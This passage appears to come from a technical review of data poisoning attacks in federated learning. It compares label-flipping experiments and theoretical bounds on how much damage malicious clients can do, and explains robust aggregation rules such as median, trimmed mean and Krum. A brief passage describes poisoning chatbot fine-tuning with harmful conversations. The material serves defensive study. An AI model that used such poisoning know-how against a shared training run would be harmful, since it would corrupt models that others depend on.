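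Total accuracy can also fall by much less than the loss in the attacked class alone would suggest, because other classes may gain recall. In the dog experiment, the 69.2-point loss of recall would by itself have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, but accuracy fell by only 3.9. The other nine classes must therefore have gained about 30 points of recall combined. Most of that gain was probably in cats, since a model that labels every dog a cat also stops labeling cats as dogs. Tolpegin and colleagues measured this effect with 10% of clients malicious: recall fell by 6.1 points for dogs and rose by 3.0 for cats. (Their other table puts the loss for dogs at 7.9 points in the same setting, which gives an idea of the noise.) The gain for cats offset about half of the loss for dogs, so total accuracy fell by roughly 0.3 points, which few people would notice.

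### Early and late attacks

Tolpegin and colleagues found that an attack that stopped at round 75 had almost no lasting effect. Recall of the attacked class dropped during the attack but recovered quickly, ending roughly where it would have been without an attack. A few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to recover. An attack that began at round 75 hurt the final model, and in their CIFAR-10 example recall ended about 10 points lower.

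Late poison is no more durable than early poison, though. In the late attacks too, recall returned to normal as soon as the server drew fewer malicious clients. When a model misclassifies dogs, every correctly labelled dog produces a large gradient, so a few mostly honest rounds can undo the damage. Late poison persists in the final model because training stops before those rounds take place. The final recall therefore depends heavily on who takes part in the last round:

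| Relabelling | Recall with a malicious client in the last round | Recall with none |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane as bird | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Automobile as truck | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| Dog as cat | 57.5% | 73.1% |
| Trouser as dress | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Coat as shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| Shirt as T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% |

The average difference is 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on Fashion-MNIST. Recall also fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when a round had three or four more malicious clients than the one before, and it rose by similar amounts when the malicious clients left.

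An attacker can do more damage if its clients take part in training more often. When Tolpegin and colleagues raised the availability of malicious clients in attacks late in training, recall of the attacked class, averaged over the last 125 rounds, could fall by more than 20 percentage points if at least 10% of clients were malicious. With fewer malicious clients, availability made little difference because there were not enough of them to fill the places in each round. At a 2% share, there is only one malicious client, which can supply at most a fifth of the average.

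Perifanis and Pavlidis in effect tested only late attacks, because their federated training started from an already trained model. With all ten clients malicious, the model misclassified more than half of the circles as donuts by round 6 and more than 80% by round 7. With three malicious clients, the errors rose far more slowly, to 11.8% of circles at round 40 and 12.6% at round 50. A longer run would probably have shown more errors with the same share of malicious clients.

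Attackers who can also alter their updates have another reason to wait. In *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances*, malicious clients relabel one type of electrical disturbance as a normal signal and wait to attack until training has nearly converged. Honest updates are then close to zero, so they do little to offset an enlarged malicious update. This attack combines data poisoning with model poisoning, so its effect is weak evidence of what relabelling alone can do.

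### Untargeted label flipping

Flipping labels in every class adds far more wrong labels to the training data for the same share of malicious clients. In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) trained a large image network on CIFAR-10 with moderately non-IID data split across 20 clients, all of which took part in each of 100 rounds. Malicious clients swapped labels within five fixed pairs of classes, such as airplane and automobile. Under plain averaging, accuracy was 74.3% with 10% of clients malicious, 61.0% with 30% and 44.2% with 40%. The 74.3% figure is probably close to clean accuracy, because a defence that excluded every attacker did no better.

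They also kept 40% of clients malicious and had them flip only some of their labels. Combining the two series gives a curve over the pooled poisoned share:

| Pooled share (approximate) | How the clients reached it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% of clients flipped everything | 74.3% |
| 10% | 40% of clients flipped a quarter | 73.6% |
| 20% | 40% of clients flipped half | 71.9% |
| 30% | 30% of clients flipped everything | 61.0% |
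| 40% | 40% of clients flipped everything | 44.2% |

Accuracy falls slowly at first and then steeply as the share of poisoned data grows. It drops by about 2 points as the share rises from 10% to 20%, by another 11 from 20% to 30%, and by another 17 from 30% to 40%. The two ways of reaching 10% differ in accuracy by less than a point, even though one involves four times as many malicious clients. This is further evidence that the number of malicious clients matters mainly because it affects the amount of poisoned data. The comparison isn't perfect, because the clients that flipped only some of their labels picked a new random set to flip in every round, so the model saw each of their examples with its correct label half or most of the time.

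As with the dogs, having mostly correct labels doesn't prevent the accuracy loss at the top of this curve. At a 40% share, 60% of the labels are still correct, and an ideal model would ignore the rest. On MNIST, with 40 of 100 clients swapping digits in pairs, the model gave the right label 49.8% of the time and the swapped label 48.9% of the time. It almost always identified the right pair, but its choice between the two digits was about as accurate as chance. The cause is unclear. Client sampling can't explain it, because every client took part in every round, and the result was the same with IID data.

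Elgharieb, Alexan and colleagues (2025), in *SpyShield*, found much milder effects on Fashion-MNIST. They tested 3 malicious clients out of 30 (10%), 10 out of 50 (20%) and 40 out of 100 (40%). In one attack, the malicious clients shifted every label by five places, and in another they shifted each label by a random one to nine places. With plain averaging, the fixed shift lowered accuracy by 1.4, 4.8 and 4.2 points at the three shares. The random shift caused no loss at 10%, a loss of 3.0 points at 20% and a loss of 6.5 points at 40%.

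*Cost-TrustFL* (2025) falls between these two studies. It trained on CIFAR-10 with 90 non-IID clients. When 30% of the clients randomly permuted their labels, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 68.3%.

Tampering with the updates did far more harm than changing labels at the same shares of malicious clients. In the *Cost-TrustFL* experiment, accuracy fell to 54.5% when malicious clients added random noise to their gradients, to 41.2% when they reversed the signs, and to 32.8% when they enlarged their updates. In Elgharieb and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 57.5% when three of 30 clients returned random weights. The same three clients lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points when they only changed labels.

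*SoK* (2025), short for "systematisation of knowledge", is a large benchmark of 15 attacks. In one experiment on MNIST, it compared 5, 10 and 24 malicious clients out of 50. Between the lowest and highest shares, accuracy fell by 15% to 35% under three model-poisoning attacks but hardly changed under three data-poisoning attacks. All three data-poisoning attacks were backdoors, which are meant to leave accuracy unchanged, and their success rates rose by roughly 4% to 37%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how label flipping affects accuracy. The figures are averages over several training set-ups and apparently include defended runs, so they are also a poor guide to results under plain averaging.

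In the benchmark's main results for plain averaging on its own, mean accuracy on MNIST was 89.6% across seven attacks that the benchmark classes as data poisoning and 62.4% across eight model-poisoning attacks. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the means were 64.2% and 57.2%. Some of the seven attacks also enlarge the malicious update, which makes them stronger than data poisoning in the strict sense.

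### Network traffic, text and medical images

Intrusion detection models label network traffic as harmless or as part of an attack. In published results, the effect of malicious clients on these models ranges from no loss of accuracy to total collapse.

In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) reversed 20%, 40% or 60% of the labels at one of three clients, and the shared detector's accuracy stayed within 0.02 percentage points of 99.96%. Each client trained 100 decision trees, and the server combined all 300 by vote instead of averaging parameters. The 200 trees from the honest clients outvoted the malicious client's 100, and Muallem and colleagues expect plain averaging to do worse. With 60% of its labels reversed, the malicious client's own trees still reached 84.33% accuracy, which is oddly high because a model that had learned those labels faithfully should get most answers wrong.

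At the other extreme, *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2024) reports that accuracy on one set of network data was 85.5% with 1% of labels flipped but only about 10% with 2% or 3% flipped. This drop probably reflects failed training more than sensitivity to poison, since so few flipped labels could not plausibly outvote the correct ones. The reported loss was about 0.68 with 1% flipped and 0.73 with 2% or 3% flipped, close to the $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ of a model that gives each of two classes a probability of one half. If the task had two classes, the model had learned almost nothing, and a tiny shift could switch its answer for nearly every input from the common class to the rare one.

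Two 2026 studies of sensor networks report results between these extremes. *SecureDyn-FL* found that plain averaging was sometimes almost as accurate as dedicated defences, which it attributes to honest updates diluting the malicious ones. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Learning for Robust Anomaly Detection* compared 20% and 30% malicious clients and reports severe degradation under plain averaging, particularly at 30%. It measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, so its results can't be compared directly with accuracy drops.

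The clearest curve for text is still the one for spam messages in the previous section. Newer work studies chatbots. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) fine-tuned two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, while 20% to 50% of clients were malicious and trained on harmful conversations. It measured the safety of the models' answers and their quality as graded by another language model. A model trained this way could become dangerous without losing accuracy in the usual sense.

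In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers for medical images of tissue and organs with five clients and studied small changes to the images that make a model misclassify them. Accuracy fell severely, but the losses depend on the size of the changes, not on the share of malicious clients.

### Comparing the curves

The table shows results for label flipping under plain averaging. A dash means there is no matching clean figure. The pooled shares are approximate where clients hold different amounts of data.

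| Study and data | Clients | Malicious share | Poisoned fraction | Pooled share | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues, CIFAR-10, one class | 50 | 40% | 10% | 4% | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, sketches, one class | 10 | 30% | 21% | 7% | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| Same | 10 | 50% | 5% | 2% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| Elgharieb and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST, fixed shift | 30 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 87.4% | 86.0% |
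| Same | 50 | 20% | 100% | 20% | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| Same | 100 | 40% | 100% | 40% | 87.1% | 82.9% |
| Same, random shift | 30 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Same | 50 | 20% | 100% | 20% | 87.7% | 84.7% |
| Same | 100 | 40% | 100% | 40% | 87.1% | 80.7% |
| *Cost-TrustFL*, CIFAR-10 | 90 | 30% | 100% | 30% | 89.1% | 68.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues, CIFAR-10, moderately non-IID | 20 | 10% | 100% | 10% | — | 74.3% |
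| Same | 20 | 30% | 100% | 30% | — | 61.0% |
| Same | 20 | 40% | 100% | 40% | — | 44.2% |
| Same, partial flips | 20 | 40% | 25% | 10% | — | 73.6% |
| Same, partial flips | 20 | 40% | 50% | 20% | — | 71.9% |
| Same, strongly non-IID | 20 | 40% | 100% | 40% | 57.6% | 43.8% |
| Same, MNIST | 100 | 40% | 100% | 40% | — | 49.8% |

Two rows match unusually closely. Rahman and colleagues on MNIST and Elgharieb and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST both trained small networks on small greyscale images in ten classes, with 40 malicious clients out of 100. Both attacks also swap labels in five pairs, since the fixed shift moves each label by five places, and with ten classes a second shift would return it to where it started. Yet one model lost about half of its accuracy and the other lost 4.2 points.

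The choice of round probably accounts for part of this gap. Elgharieb and colleagues report the highest accuracy in 250 rounds, while Rahman and colleagues average the last ten. If accuracy varies between rounds as much as it did for Tolpegin and colleagues, it can be much higher in the best round than in a typical one. Elgharieb and colleagues also chose new malicious clients in every round, so an image mislabelled in one round was usually labelled correctly in the next. In the other experiment, the same images stayed mislabelled throughout. The data sets and training settings also differ, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

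Accuracy loss also depends on the model and how it is trained. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 78.3% in one study and 89.1% in another, so losing the same number of points is a larger relative loss in the first. A pretrained model may be harder to poison, since relabelling 21% of the circles had no effect on the pretrained sketch model of Perifanis and Pavlidis. When Tolpegin and colleagues trained a whole network from scratch, relabelling 20% of the dogs lowered recall by 25 points. But relabelling 20% of the trousers lowered it by only 2, so the choice of class may matter as much as whether the model was pretrained.

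Non-IID data can make an attack look weaker than it is. With 40% of clients malicious, Rahman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model ended at similar accuracy on IID data (42.1%), moderately non-IID data (44.2%) and strongly non-IID data (43.8%). The strongly non-IID model lost only about 14 points because it reached just 57.6% without an attack, while the moderately non-IID model lost around 30.

Elgharieb and colleagues increased the total number of clients along with the malicious share, using 30 clients for the 10% share, 50 for 20% and 100 for 40%. Each step on their curve therefore also changes how many models the server averages. Comparing the shares at a fixed number of clients would separate the two effects.

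Few of these experiments include enough runs to measure small differences reliably. Elgharieb and colleagues ran each setting once, and their model scored 0.2 points higher with 10% of clients flipping labels at random than with no attack. Rahman and colleagues ran each setting three times. With 40% of clients malicious, the standard deviation was 0.5 points for the moderately non-IID model and 9.1 points for the strongly non-IID one.

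Repeated runs matter even more when clients hold different data, because the result then depends on which clients are malicious. Perifanis and Pavlidis picked a new random set of malicious clients for each share. The five picked at 50% included only one of the three clients that held most of the circles, so the curve goes down and then up again. Tolpegin and colleagues drew a new set of malicious clients for each of their ten runs, which averages out this chance variation.

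## What theory says about the damage a given share can do

The accuracy losses measured in experiments depend on the network, the data and the attack, so they do not show how much harm a cleverer attacker could do or how much a better learning method could prevent. A few theorems set limits that hold for every learning algorithm. Most of them rely on the fact that no algorithm can tell which of two truths is real if both could have produced the same training data.

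### A floor under the error

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, analysed a model of bad data that Leslie Valiant had proposed in 1985. A learner asks for examples one at a time. With probability $1-\beta$ it gets an honest example, and with probability $\beta$ an adversary supplies any input and any label. The adversary knows the right answers, the distribution of honest data and the current state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can then guarantee an error below

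$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 11%. More data or computing power does not lower it, and the proof requires only a very weak condition on the set of models the learner chooses from.

A simplified version of the argument uses 1,000 photos, of which 100 are malicious. Of the 900 honest photos, 100 (one in nine) show an unusual animal, which is either a kind of cat or a kind of dog, and all of these are labelled correctly. If the animal is a cat, the adversary adds 100 more photos of it labelled "dog". If it is a dog, the adversary labels them "cat". The training data is the same in both cases, with 200 photos of the animal, half with each label. Whichever label the model learns for the animal is therefore wrong in one of the two cases, and the model then misclassifies one honest photo in nine.

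The majority argument for label flipping gave a threshold of 50%, but 10% is enough here because the adversary aims all of the poison at one rare kind of input. A malicious client that only flips labels usually can't do this. If ten clients hold random samples of 100 photos each, one of them has about 11 photos of the animal, and if it relabels those, they are still far outnumbered by the 100 correctly labelled ones that the other nine clients hold between them. The client would need to add many more photos of the animal or already hold most of them, as three of the ten clients did with the circles in Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiment.

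An adversary who can see all the data and choose which examples to corrupt is stronger still. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2002 result by Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz that no learner can get its error below $2\beta$ more than half the time in this case. The same example shows why. If 200 of the 1,000 photos show the unusual animal, the adversary can relabel 100 of them and again produce a tie, this time over a fifth of the data.

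These figures are worst cases. The theorem guarantees that some combination of data and attack does this much damage, but a given attack with 10% of the data need not lower accuracy by 11 points. In the spam experiment described earlier, flipping about 10% of the pooled labels lowered accuracy by less than one point.

In theory, random label noise is far less harmful than adversarial noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that, with two classes, many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy as long as the share of randomly flipped labels stays below one half. Under adversarial noise, the error essentially cannot fall below the noise rate. An experiment with random flips is therefore a poor guide to the worst an attacker could do with the same share of the data.

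Kearns and Li also show that if the set of models is finite and there is enough data, choosing the model that disagrees with the fewest training labels keeps the error below about $4\beta$. Together with the lower limit, this puts the best possible worst-case guarantee at $\beta = 0.1$ between 11% and 40%. Achieving the 40% guarantee may take an impractical amount of computing, since the learner might have to try every model.

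Getting close to the floor also takes a lot of data. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* shows that a learner that wants an error of at most $\varepsilon$ needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta^2} + \frac{d}{\Delta}$$

examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the actual noise rate and the highest rate at which that error is possible, and $d$ measures how flexible the set of models is. For an error of 10%, the highest possible noise rate is $0.1/1.1 \approx 9.1\%$. When the noise rate rises from 8% to 9%, the gap shrinks by a factor of 12, so the first term grows by a factor of 144 and the second by 12.

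### Raising the chance of a bad outcome

The malicious-noise model treats all the data as one stream. In *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019) studied data from $m$ separate parties, $k$ of which an adversary controls. When a controlled party sends an example, the adversary can draw it from a different distribution, as long as that distribution is within total variation distance $p$ of the honest one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Roughly, the adversary can change a fraction $p$ of each controlled party's data.

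The theorem concerns any bad outcome that is a yes-or-no property of the final model, such as misclassifying a particular test image or having an error above 20%. If this outcome has probability $\mu$ without an attack, there is always an attack that raises it to at least about

$$\mu^{\,1-pk/m}$$

An attack that runs in a reasonable time falls slightly short of this figure, but the adversary can make the shortfall as small as it likes by computing for longer.

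Suppose a model has a 5% chance of misclassifying a certain image. If the adversary controls 5% of the parties and can change all of their data, then $pk/m = 0.05$ and the chance rises to $0.05^{0.95} \approx 0.058$. If it controls half the parties, the chance rises to $0.05^{0.5} \approx 0.22$. The table gives other cases.

| Chance without an attack | $pk/m = 0.05$ | $pk/m = 0.1$ | $pk/m = 0.5$ |
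|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.20% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 22% |
| 20% | 22% | 23% | 45% |

The damage the theorem guarantees depends on the number of malicious clients and the poisoned fraction only through their product, which is the pooled poisoned share when all clients hold equal amounts of data. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that the number of malicious clients matters more than the amount of poisoned data. It doesn't rule the idea out either, because it gives the damage an attacker can always do, and particular attacks may do more.

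The proof is short enough to sketch. Think of a training run as the sequence of examples that the parties send, and write $q$ for $pk/m$. An adversary who controlled every example could keep redrawing them until the run was heading for the bad outcome. That would make each bad run $1/\mu$ times as likely as before, so their total probability would go from $\mu$ to 1. An adversary who controls each example with probability $q$ makes each bad run, on average, at least $(1/\mu)^q$ times as likely. The total is then at least

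$$\mu \times (1/\mu)^q = \mu^{1-q}$$

The average is over random choices of the $k$ parties, so some set must do at least this well. The theorem does not guarantee this for every set, since a party with ten examples may be of little use to an attacker if the others have thousands.

Mahloujifar and colleagues call the attack universal because it works against any learning method, including those with built-in defences. It leaves the labels correct, since the adversary only influences which honest-looking examples appear. But the attack needs some randomness to exploit, so if the bad outcome never happens without an attack, then $\mu = 0$ and the bound is also zero.

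For the same reason, the theorem implies little about average accuracy. Its second part shows that an attack can raise the average error to at least about $E[R^{1+q}]/E[R]^q$, where $R$ is the error without an attack, which varies from run to run. If $R$ averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, this bound is only about 10.15% even with $q = 0.5$. Flipping labels can do much more harm than that against plain averaging, so the bound does not predict how much damage a determined attacker would do.

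### When it helps to know who supplied the data

The tie between 100 cat labels and 100 dog labels in the unusual-animal example disappears once the learner can group the photos by client. Suppose ten clients supply 100 photos each and one of them is malicious. The nine honest clients have about 11 photos of the animal each, all labelled "cat", and the malicious client has 100, all labelled "dog". Nine clients therefore label the animal a cat and only one labels it a dog.

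Konstantinov and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They proved that a learner can get as close as it likes to the best possible error, even though some of the sources supply arbitrary data, under these conditions:

- Fewer than half of the sources are malicious.
- All honest sources draw their data from the same distribution.
- The amount of data from each source keeps growing.
- The set of models has a property called uniform convergence, which means that with enough data, the average loss on a sample is close to the true average loss for every model in the set at once.

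The result holds even if the adversary knows the learning algorithm and looks at everyone's data before deciding which sources to corrupt.

The learner in the proof first measures the distance between each pair of data sets, which is the largest difference in average loss that any model has between the two. It trusts a source if the source is close to at least half of the others, and then trains on all the trusted data together. With enough data, honest sources are close to one another, so the learner trusts them all. It can also trust a malicious source, but only if that source is close to at least one honest source, in which case training on its data does little harm.

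With $N$ sources of $s$ examples each and a malicious share $\alpha$, the error in excess of the best possible is typically on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)Ns}} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}}$$

again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is what the learner would get from the honest data alone, and the second is the price of not knowing who is honest. For 20 hospitals with 1,000 records each, four of them malicious, the sum is about $0.008 + 0.006 = 0.014$. A single honest hospital that trained alone would get $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.032$. An honest participant can therefore gain from joining even when a fifth of the others are malicious.

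Merging the data loses this advantage. Konstantinov and colleagues show that if a learner pools all the data and ignores the sources, an adversary can in some cases push the error above $\alpha/(8(1-\alpha))$ with a probability of more than 1 in 20. With a fifth of the sources malicious, this error threshold is about 3%, however much data there is. FedAvg with one gradient step per round is a learner of this kind. The server knows which client sent each update, but plain averaging doesn't use that information.

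The amount of data per source matters more than the number of sources. With $s$ examples per source, the adversary can in some cases push the error above $\alpha/(8s)$, again with a probability of more than 1 in 20, and adding sources does not reduce this lower bound. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, the bound is a negligible 0.0025% with 1,000 examples per client, but 0.25% with ten, even in a federation of a million phones. Because this is a lower bound, the actual harm from having little data per client could be much higher.

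The theorem that guarantees an attack against every learner is compatible with the one that guarantees a learner that overcomes every attack, because the attack of Mahloujifar and colleagues only increases the chance of a failure that could have happened anyway. As honest data accumulates, the probability $\mu$ of a large error without an attack falls towards zero, and for a fixed $pk/m$ below 1, so does $\mu^{1-pk/m}$.

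Federated learning often breaks the condition that all honest sources draw from the same distribution. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, its data will differ from the other hospitals', and the filter may throw it out along with the malicious data. The filter also has to compare the data sets directly, which the server in FL can't do because the data stays with the clients. So although the theorem shows that the information needed to resist poisoning can exist, a federated server may not be able to get at it.

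### When poisoned data can do as much as a poisoned update

In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker who can only choose data can produce the same shared model as one who can write updates directly. They were replying to Shejwalkar and colleagues, who had argued that arbitrary updates are an unrealistic threat in most deployed systems.

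Their setting is personalised FL, in which each client $n$ keeps its own model $\theta_n$ as well as helping to train a shared one, $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the loss on client $n$'s data. The second sum pulls each client's model and the shared model towards each other, with a strength set by $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is very large, all the models nearly coincide and the result is close to ordinary FL. Each client sends the server only its pull on the shared model.

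The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that a malicious client sends false gradients that eventually settle down to a fixed value, and that these bring the shared model to some target. There is then a fixed local model that would exert nearly the same pull.
2. The client can label a large amount of data in accordance with that local model. If it then trains honestly on this data, it ends up with nearly the same local model.
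3. The shared model therefore ends up as close to the target as the attacker wants.

The first step requires convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training can get stuck) and a constant step size. The second requires that any client with enough data can recover the model behind its labels, whatever the other clients do. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression have this property. The false gradients must also converge, so the theorem does not cover an attacker who keeps changing them.

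The theorem is consistent with some gradients being impossible to produce with data, because it matches only where training ends, not each update along the way. In this form of FL, a client's pull on the shared model is also proportional to the distance between that model and its own, so a client can pull very hard by training its own model to be far away. The theorem puts no limit on how much data the attacker needs, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a given poisoned share.

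In an experiment on MNIST, ten honest clients held 6,000 digits each, and a single malicious client tried to make the shared model classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. It succeeded with 2,000 artificial images, equal to 3.3% of the honest clients' combined data. When Valadi and colleagues gave random labels to 7.2% of the pooled CIFAR-10 data, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The models and the form of FL differ, but the gap suggests that an attacker can do much more by designing examples than by relabelling existing ones.

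The 3.3% figure has major limitations. The classifier was linear, and the artificial images had pixel values outside the normal range, so a simple check might have caught them. A version of the attack with valid pixel values worked equally well but needed much more data. A false-gradient attack with the same goal failed when the researchers replaced the squared distance in the formula with the plain distance, which caps each client's influence.

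Deep networks generally do not meet the theorem's conditions. One reason is that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not what the network computes, so the data do not determine a single local model. The theory essentially applies if all layers except the last are frozen, as they were in the sketch experiment of Perifanis and Pavlidis. But the attacker must then be able to make inputs that produce any chosen set of values at the last frozen layer, which relabelling circles as donuts does not allow.

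### Why differences between honest clients set a limit

The equivalence lets Farhadkhani and colleagues carry over known limits on arbitrary updates to poisoned data. No algorithm can give a useful guarantee when half or more of the clients are malicious. With $M$ malicious clients out of $N$, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model will be closer to the average of the honest clients' preferred models than

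$$\frac{M}{N-M}$$

times the largest distance between any two of those preferred models. For one malicious client in ten, this is one ninth. It is the same ratio as in the malicious-noise bound, though it measures a distance between models and not a rate of errors.

A small example shows where the ratio comes from. Nine clients report 0 as the right value of a parameter, and one reports 10. If the client that reports 10 is malicious, the correct answer is 0, because all the honest clients report 0. If one of the other nine is malicious instead, the correct answer is the average of eight honest 0s and one honest 10, which is $10/9 \approx 1.1$. The algorithm receives the same reports in both cases, so if it answers 0, it is right in the first case but off by 1.1 in the second, which is a ninth of the distance between 0 and 10.

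Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, later removed the need for personalised models. They showed that, for a broad class of loss functions that includes some non-convex ones, the best possible guarantee against poisoned data is the same as the best against arbitrary updates, up to constant factors. Suppose that $M$ of the $N$ clients have entirely poisoned data, with $M$ less than half of $N$, and that every other client has a poisoned fraction $p$. The loss above the minimum that even the best algorithm must accept in the worst case is then proportional to

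$$\frac{M}{N}\,\zeta^2 + p\,\sigma^2$$

Here $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ from one another, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the gradients of individual examples differ within a client.

In this formula, the harm done by a given amount of poison depends on how it is spread across clients. Suppose that 10% of the data is poisoned. If 10% of the clients hold all the poison, the unavoidable loss is proportional to $0.1\,\zeta^2$. If 10% of each client's data is poisoned, the loss is proportional to $0.1\,\sigma^2$. A few fully poisoned clients therefore do more harm than the same amount of poison spread evenly when clients differ a lot from one another. The formula implies the opposite when their data is nearly identical, because the algorithm can then detect a fully poisoned client by how much it differs from the rest.

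Both statements are about the best algorithm for each case, which is not plain averaging. The proof uses a version of the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values. Plain averaging has no step for detecting unusual clients, which may be why the experiments that held the pooled share fixed found little difference between concentrated and spread-out poison.

### Typical attackers, deep networks and split learning

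The attackers in these theorems are much better informed than real ones are likely to be. Kearns and Li's adversary knows the right answers and the learner's state. The adversary in the multi-party theorem can sample from every party's honest data distribution and repeatedly simulate the rest of training. Someone who only mislabels photos on a few phones can do neither, and will usually do less damage than the worst case allows.

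Poisoning can also do more damage in real training than the theoretical minimum. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment with swapped MNIST digits, the network chose between the two digits no better than chance, even though most of the labels were correct. The theorems describe what the best learner could achieve, and a neural network trained with FedAvg may do much worse.

The negative results of Kearns and Li and of Mahloujifar and colleagues apply to deep networks as much as to any other model. The positive result about separate sources is harder to apply to deep networks, because a large network can often fit almost any labels, including random ones. For nearly any two honest data sets, some setting of the network's parameters therefore gets one set right and the other wrong. The filter would measure every pair of sources as far apart, and it could not pick out the malicious ones until each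 source had far more data than the network could memorise.

Of these results, the multi-party theorem extends most directly to SL, because it allows any pattern of interaction between the parties, including clients training in turn. Mahloujifar and colleagues do not discuss SL, but their bound should hold for it with the same product, $pk/m$. The malicious-noise bound also applies, because it covers every learner.

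The results of Farhadkhani and colleagues apply less well to split learning because they assume a server that combines updates from all the clients in each round. Clients in split learning train one after another, so their order could matter a great deal, but none of these bounds includes it. The multi-party bound averages over which parties the adversary controls, so it can't show whether a malicious client does more harm by going last.

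## How robust aggregation changes the curve

A federated server can't inspect the clients' data, but it sees each client's update. It can replace the average of these updates with a robust aggregation rule, which limits how far one unusual update can move the model. Robust rules work very well against extreme updates. They are less reliable against label flipping, because a client with flipped labels usually sends an ordinary-looking update, while an honest client with unusual data may send a strange one.

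### Why one client can control an average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted average can withstand even one Byzantine client, meaning a client that may send anything at all. Suppose the server combines the updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ with fixed, non-zero weights $\lambda_i$, and client $n$ wants the result to be some vector $U$. It sends

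$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\right)$$

and the weighted sum is then exactly $U$. A small weight doesn't prevent this, because the client can simply send a larger update. The server would have to set the weight to zero, and for that it would need to know which client is malicious.

A client that only poisons its data is much more limited. It doesn't know the other clients' updates, which the formula requires, and it has to send whatever its data produces. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how large such an update can be in softmax regression, a classifier with a single layer. For an example with inputs $a$, the gradient for the weights of class $k$ is

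$$-a\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[\text{label}=k] - p_k\bigr)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The bracket lies between −1 and 1 whatever the label is. With ten classes, someone who relabels the example can choose between only ten gradients, and none of them is longer than $2\lVert a\rVert$. Peng and colleagues have no such proof for neural networks, but the poisoned gradients stayed bounded in the small networks they trained.

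### Three robust rules on five updates

Suppose five clients each send an update with two parameters, and client E is malicious. Krum, the third rule below, uses the last column.

| Client | First parameter | Second parameter | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| C | 8 | 22 | 18 |
| D | 11 | 21 | 12 |
| E | 100 | −100 | 44,168 |

The four honest updates average (10.25, 20.25). Including E changes the average to (28.2, −3.8), which nearly triples the first parameter and reverses the sign of the second.

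To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the five values of each parameter separately and takes the middle one. The first parameter's sorted values are 8, 10, 11, 12 and 100, so its median is 11. The second parameter's are −100, 18, 20, 21 and 22, so its median is 20. The result is (11, 20), a combination that no client sent.

The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. The server drops a chosen share of the values from each end and averages the rest. With a share of 20%, it drops one value from each end, so the averages are $(10+11+12)/3 = 11$ and $(18+20+21)/3 \approx 19.7$. This removes E's values, but also two honest values from client C.

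Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates and returns the one with the lowest score. If at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, which here means two neighbours. A's nearest neighbour is D, at a squared distance of $1^2+1^2=2$, and B and C are next, both at 8. A's score is therefore $2+8=10$, the lowest, so Krum returns A's update, (10, 20).

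If E had sent a million instead of 100, all three results would be the same.

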